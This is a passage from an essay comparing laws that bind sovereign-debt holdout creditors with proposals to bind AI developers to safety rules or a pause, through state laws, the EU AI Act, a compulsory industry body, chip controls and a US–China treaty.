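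Belgium's 2015 law lets a court limit a creditor to the price it paid for a claim if the claim is plainly out of proportion to that price and there is another sign of abuse, such as a refusal to join a restructuring or a habit of suing debtors. A fund that bought a claim at 30% of face value could then collect no more than that 30%, and would lose money after paying its lawyers. NML challenged the law, but Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2018.

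According to the IMF, no debtor had invoked the British law, the Belgian law or a similar French law by September 2025. The laws may deter lawsuits, but funds can also avoid them by suing in New York.

Iraq received much wider protection. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the United Nations Security Council told all member states to shield Iraq's oil and oil revenue from lawsuits and seizure. Creditors could still win judgments, but they could not collect from Iraq's main source of income. The Paris Club governments agreed in 2004 to cancel 80 percent of Iraq's debt to them, and most private creditors accepted comparable terms. The Council renewed the protection until mid-2011.

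The shield worked everywhere because Security Council resolutions can bind every UN member. It also needed all five permanent members to consent or at least abstain. They agreed because they wanted to rebuild Iraq. No other debtor has had such help since. The IMF has called laws that limit creditors' recoveries or protect debtors' assets a last resort, to be used only for a limited time.

### New York's stalled bills

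New York's legislature has the most power over holdouts, because New York law governs more than half of the world's sovereign bonds. Its main proposal is a bill on champerty, the old offence of buying a claim in order to sue on it. In 2004 New York exempted claims above $500,000, according to Octus' *NY State Assembly Adjourns Without Passing Sovereign Debt Champerty Bill*. The bill would remove that exemption for certain claims on foreign governments.

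The bill would also lower the interest rate on unpaid claims. New York set the rate at 9 percent in 1981, when market rates were much higher, and the bill would tie it to the yield on one-year US Treasury debt. If that yield averaged 4 percent, a claim of 100 would grow to 140 over ten years instead of 190.

The state Senate passed the bill in June 2026, as it had the year before. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that securities industry trade groups opposed it, saying it would damage New York as a financial and legal centre. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie did not bring it to a vote, and supporters blamed the financial lobby (Edwards, 2026, *How Do You Protect Puerto Rico From NYC's Vulture Capitalists?*).

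The New York State Senate's *Sovereign Debt Stability Act* would go further and create something like chapter 11 for sovereign states, with a petition, a check of what each creditor is owed and a vote on a plan. A bill for such a procedure was in committee from January 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025). It will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year term ends at the close of 2026.

Creditors have already prepared for a move away from New York law. Under Sri Lanka's new bonds, holders of 20 percent of each series can demand a vote on switching to English law, and Suriname's bonds let a simple majority change the governing law. The IMF has so far seen no shift away from New York law in new bonds. But New York's legislature can bind creditors only while investors choose to use the state's law, and a government that regulated AI developers strictly would face the same difficulty,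 since developers could move elsewhere.

### Who has power over AI developers?

A developer that refuses to join a pause has no claim that a legislature can rewrite, but it does need chips, data centres, staff and customers, and governments control access to some of these. The table compares the main proposals and laws by whom they would reach and what a developer could lose by refusing.

| Rule | What a refuser could lose | Chinese developers | Open-weight models |
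|---|---|---|---|
| American state laws | Modest fines | Those that are large enough and do business there | Covered only if the developer is large enough |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue | Those that offer models in Europe | The largest are covered, but not every copy |
| US industry body | The right to operate in the United States | Their American business only | American publishers, before release |
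| Chip controls | Future chips | All that depend on foreign chips or equipment | New large models only |
| US–Chinese agreement | Chips, trade and possibly the project itself | All, if Beijing enforces it | New models, but not those already published |

The American state laws are the mildest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer that breaks its own framework. This makes promises that were once voluntary enforceable, although a company can still rewrite them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

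New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

None of the three laws requires a developer to stop training or limits how fast it may go. In the earlier example, hiding a failed test was worth $300 million to a developer, so a $1 million fine would hardly deter it, though public exposure might. The laws also miss smaller developers. California's applies only to models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that drew worldwide attention in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴, one twenty-fifth of that threshold.

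### Europe's code and the companies that refused it

The European Union has come closest to binding developers that refuse to sign. Its AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no leading Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

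A company that refuses the code is still bound by the act, and in this one respect the arrangement resembles a cramdown. Meta has to show by other means that it complies, and the act gave the Commission power to impose fines from August 2026. The maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

But a developer can leave a market more easily than a creditor can leave a bankruptcy. In 2024 Meta held back a new model from Europe, complaining that the rules were unpredictable. The duties also apply mostly to models supplied in Europe, so they offer little control over a company that trains a powerful model in Texas and uses it only for its own research, which a pause would have to cover.

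Open weights are even harder to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them. The EU act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to that group.

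The Chinese government has more direct power over Chinese developers than any foreign regulator does. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public AI services before launch. It could stop a training run in Hangzhou, while the US and the EU can only persuade or pressure it to do so.

### An industry body that companies must join

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes regulating AI companies the way the United States regulates stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by the industry.

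Under the plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every AI company above set levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join a similar body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Small changes to a test could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them, and larger changes would go through public comment first. If a model scored above a limit on a test for biological risks, its developer would have to run further tests before release, and the body could suspend the model if the developer skipped them.

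Unlike a collective action clause among volunteers, compulsory membership could bind companies that never wanted to join, as well as those that voted against a rule. Congress could also exempt the body's rules from antitrust law, as it has in effect done for brokers. Thomas contrasts compulsory membership with SB 813, a California bill under which the state would license private bodies to check AI companies, and companies that passed would gain protection from some lawsuits. Joining would be voluntary, so a company willing to do without the protection could stay out.

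Congress has given farmers a similar power since the 1930s. Under an agricultural marketing order, the government can limit how much of a crop reaches the market if two-thirds of the growers who vote approve, counted by number or by volume. The order then binds the businesses that handle the crop, including those that buy from growers who voted no. Congress could let a supermajority of AI developers approve a safety standard that binds every company above a certain size. This would be the closest AI equivalent of Greece's 2012 law.

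Courts might object to some limits on AI developers, as the Supreme Court did to part of the raisin marketing order. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government had to pay growers for the raisins it made them hand over. A limit on training would transfer no property to the government, so a developer would have a weaker claim to compensation. A ban on publishing weights might meet more resistance, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

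Thomas considers an industry body the easiest kind of AI regulation to pass. Companies would get one national standard instead of many state ones, and safety advocates would get enforceable rules. But his proposal mostly covers testing and release, and the board might refuse to set a limit on pace. The body would also lose much of its value if its members feared that Chinese companies outside it were catching up.

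### Chips as leverage

Every frontier developer needs advanced chips, which few countries can make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced ones, and only a handful of factories use those machines. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on this narrow supply. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked chips and controlled exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. NML won against Argentina in a similar way, because the court's orders reached the banks that carried the payments.

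Cutting off a developer's chip supply works slowly. If its computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, an embargo that stopped all growth would leave it with 40 percent of what it had planned after one year and 16 percent after two. Its existing chips would still work, and at the speed assumed earlier, a thousand of them could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 19 days. An embargo could therefore hold back the largest new models while doing almost nothing to limit smaller ones or people who adapt published weights.

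Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China would fail without enforcement elsewhere, because the next closest country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a forbidden project.

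The draft would bind non-signatories more firmly than any debt law does, but it depends on a step that nobody has taken. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would be giving up its lead. An embargo by the United States and its allies alone would be much easier to arrange, but it would give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the embargo each year.

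### Would incumbents use the power against newcomers?

Established companies often shape the rules that regulate them, and they might well try to do so through an AI body with its members on the board. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so complying would add little to the cost of entry. New companies and their investors could object during public comment, and the agency could strike down an unfair rule. He also points out that companies already lobby in private, whereas the body would have to publish its proposals.

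His answer deals with the cost of paperwork better than with the content of the rules. If the body required two years of incident-free operation before a company could train a model above a certain size, every existing member might qualify immediately, but a new company would have to wait two years, however much money it had. A ban on open weights would hurt companies that rely on them to win users from better-known rivals, even if the members adopted it for good safety reasons.

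On a board with 12 member companies and 13 independent directors, the companies would need only one independent director's support to win any vote on which they agreed. Thomas acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power, and wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. The SEC had to step in at FINRA's predecessor in the 1990s, after an outcry over dealers who kept investors' trading costs high by avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. It required more public members on the governing board. An AI body could start with those safeguards and a requirement that the agency approve any rule that treated new companies differently from old ones.

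Countries could raise the same objection to a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would initially put only the United States and China on its governing council, though they could admit others. The limits on training would apply to everyone, but people could go on using existing models, so the countries with the best models would keep much of their advantage. The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty also let the countries that already had the weapons keep them. India refused to sign it and tested a bomb in 1974.
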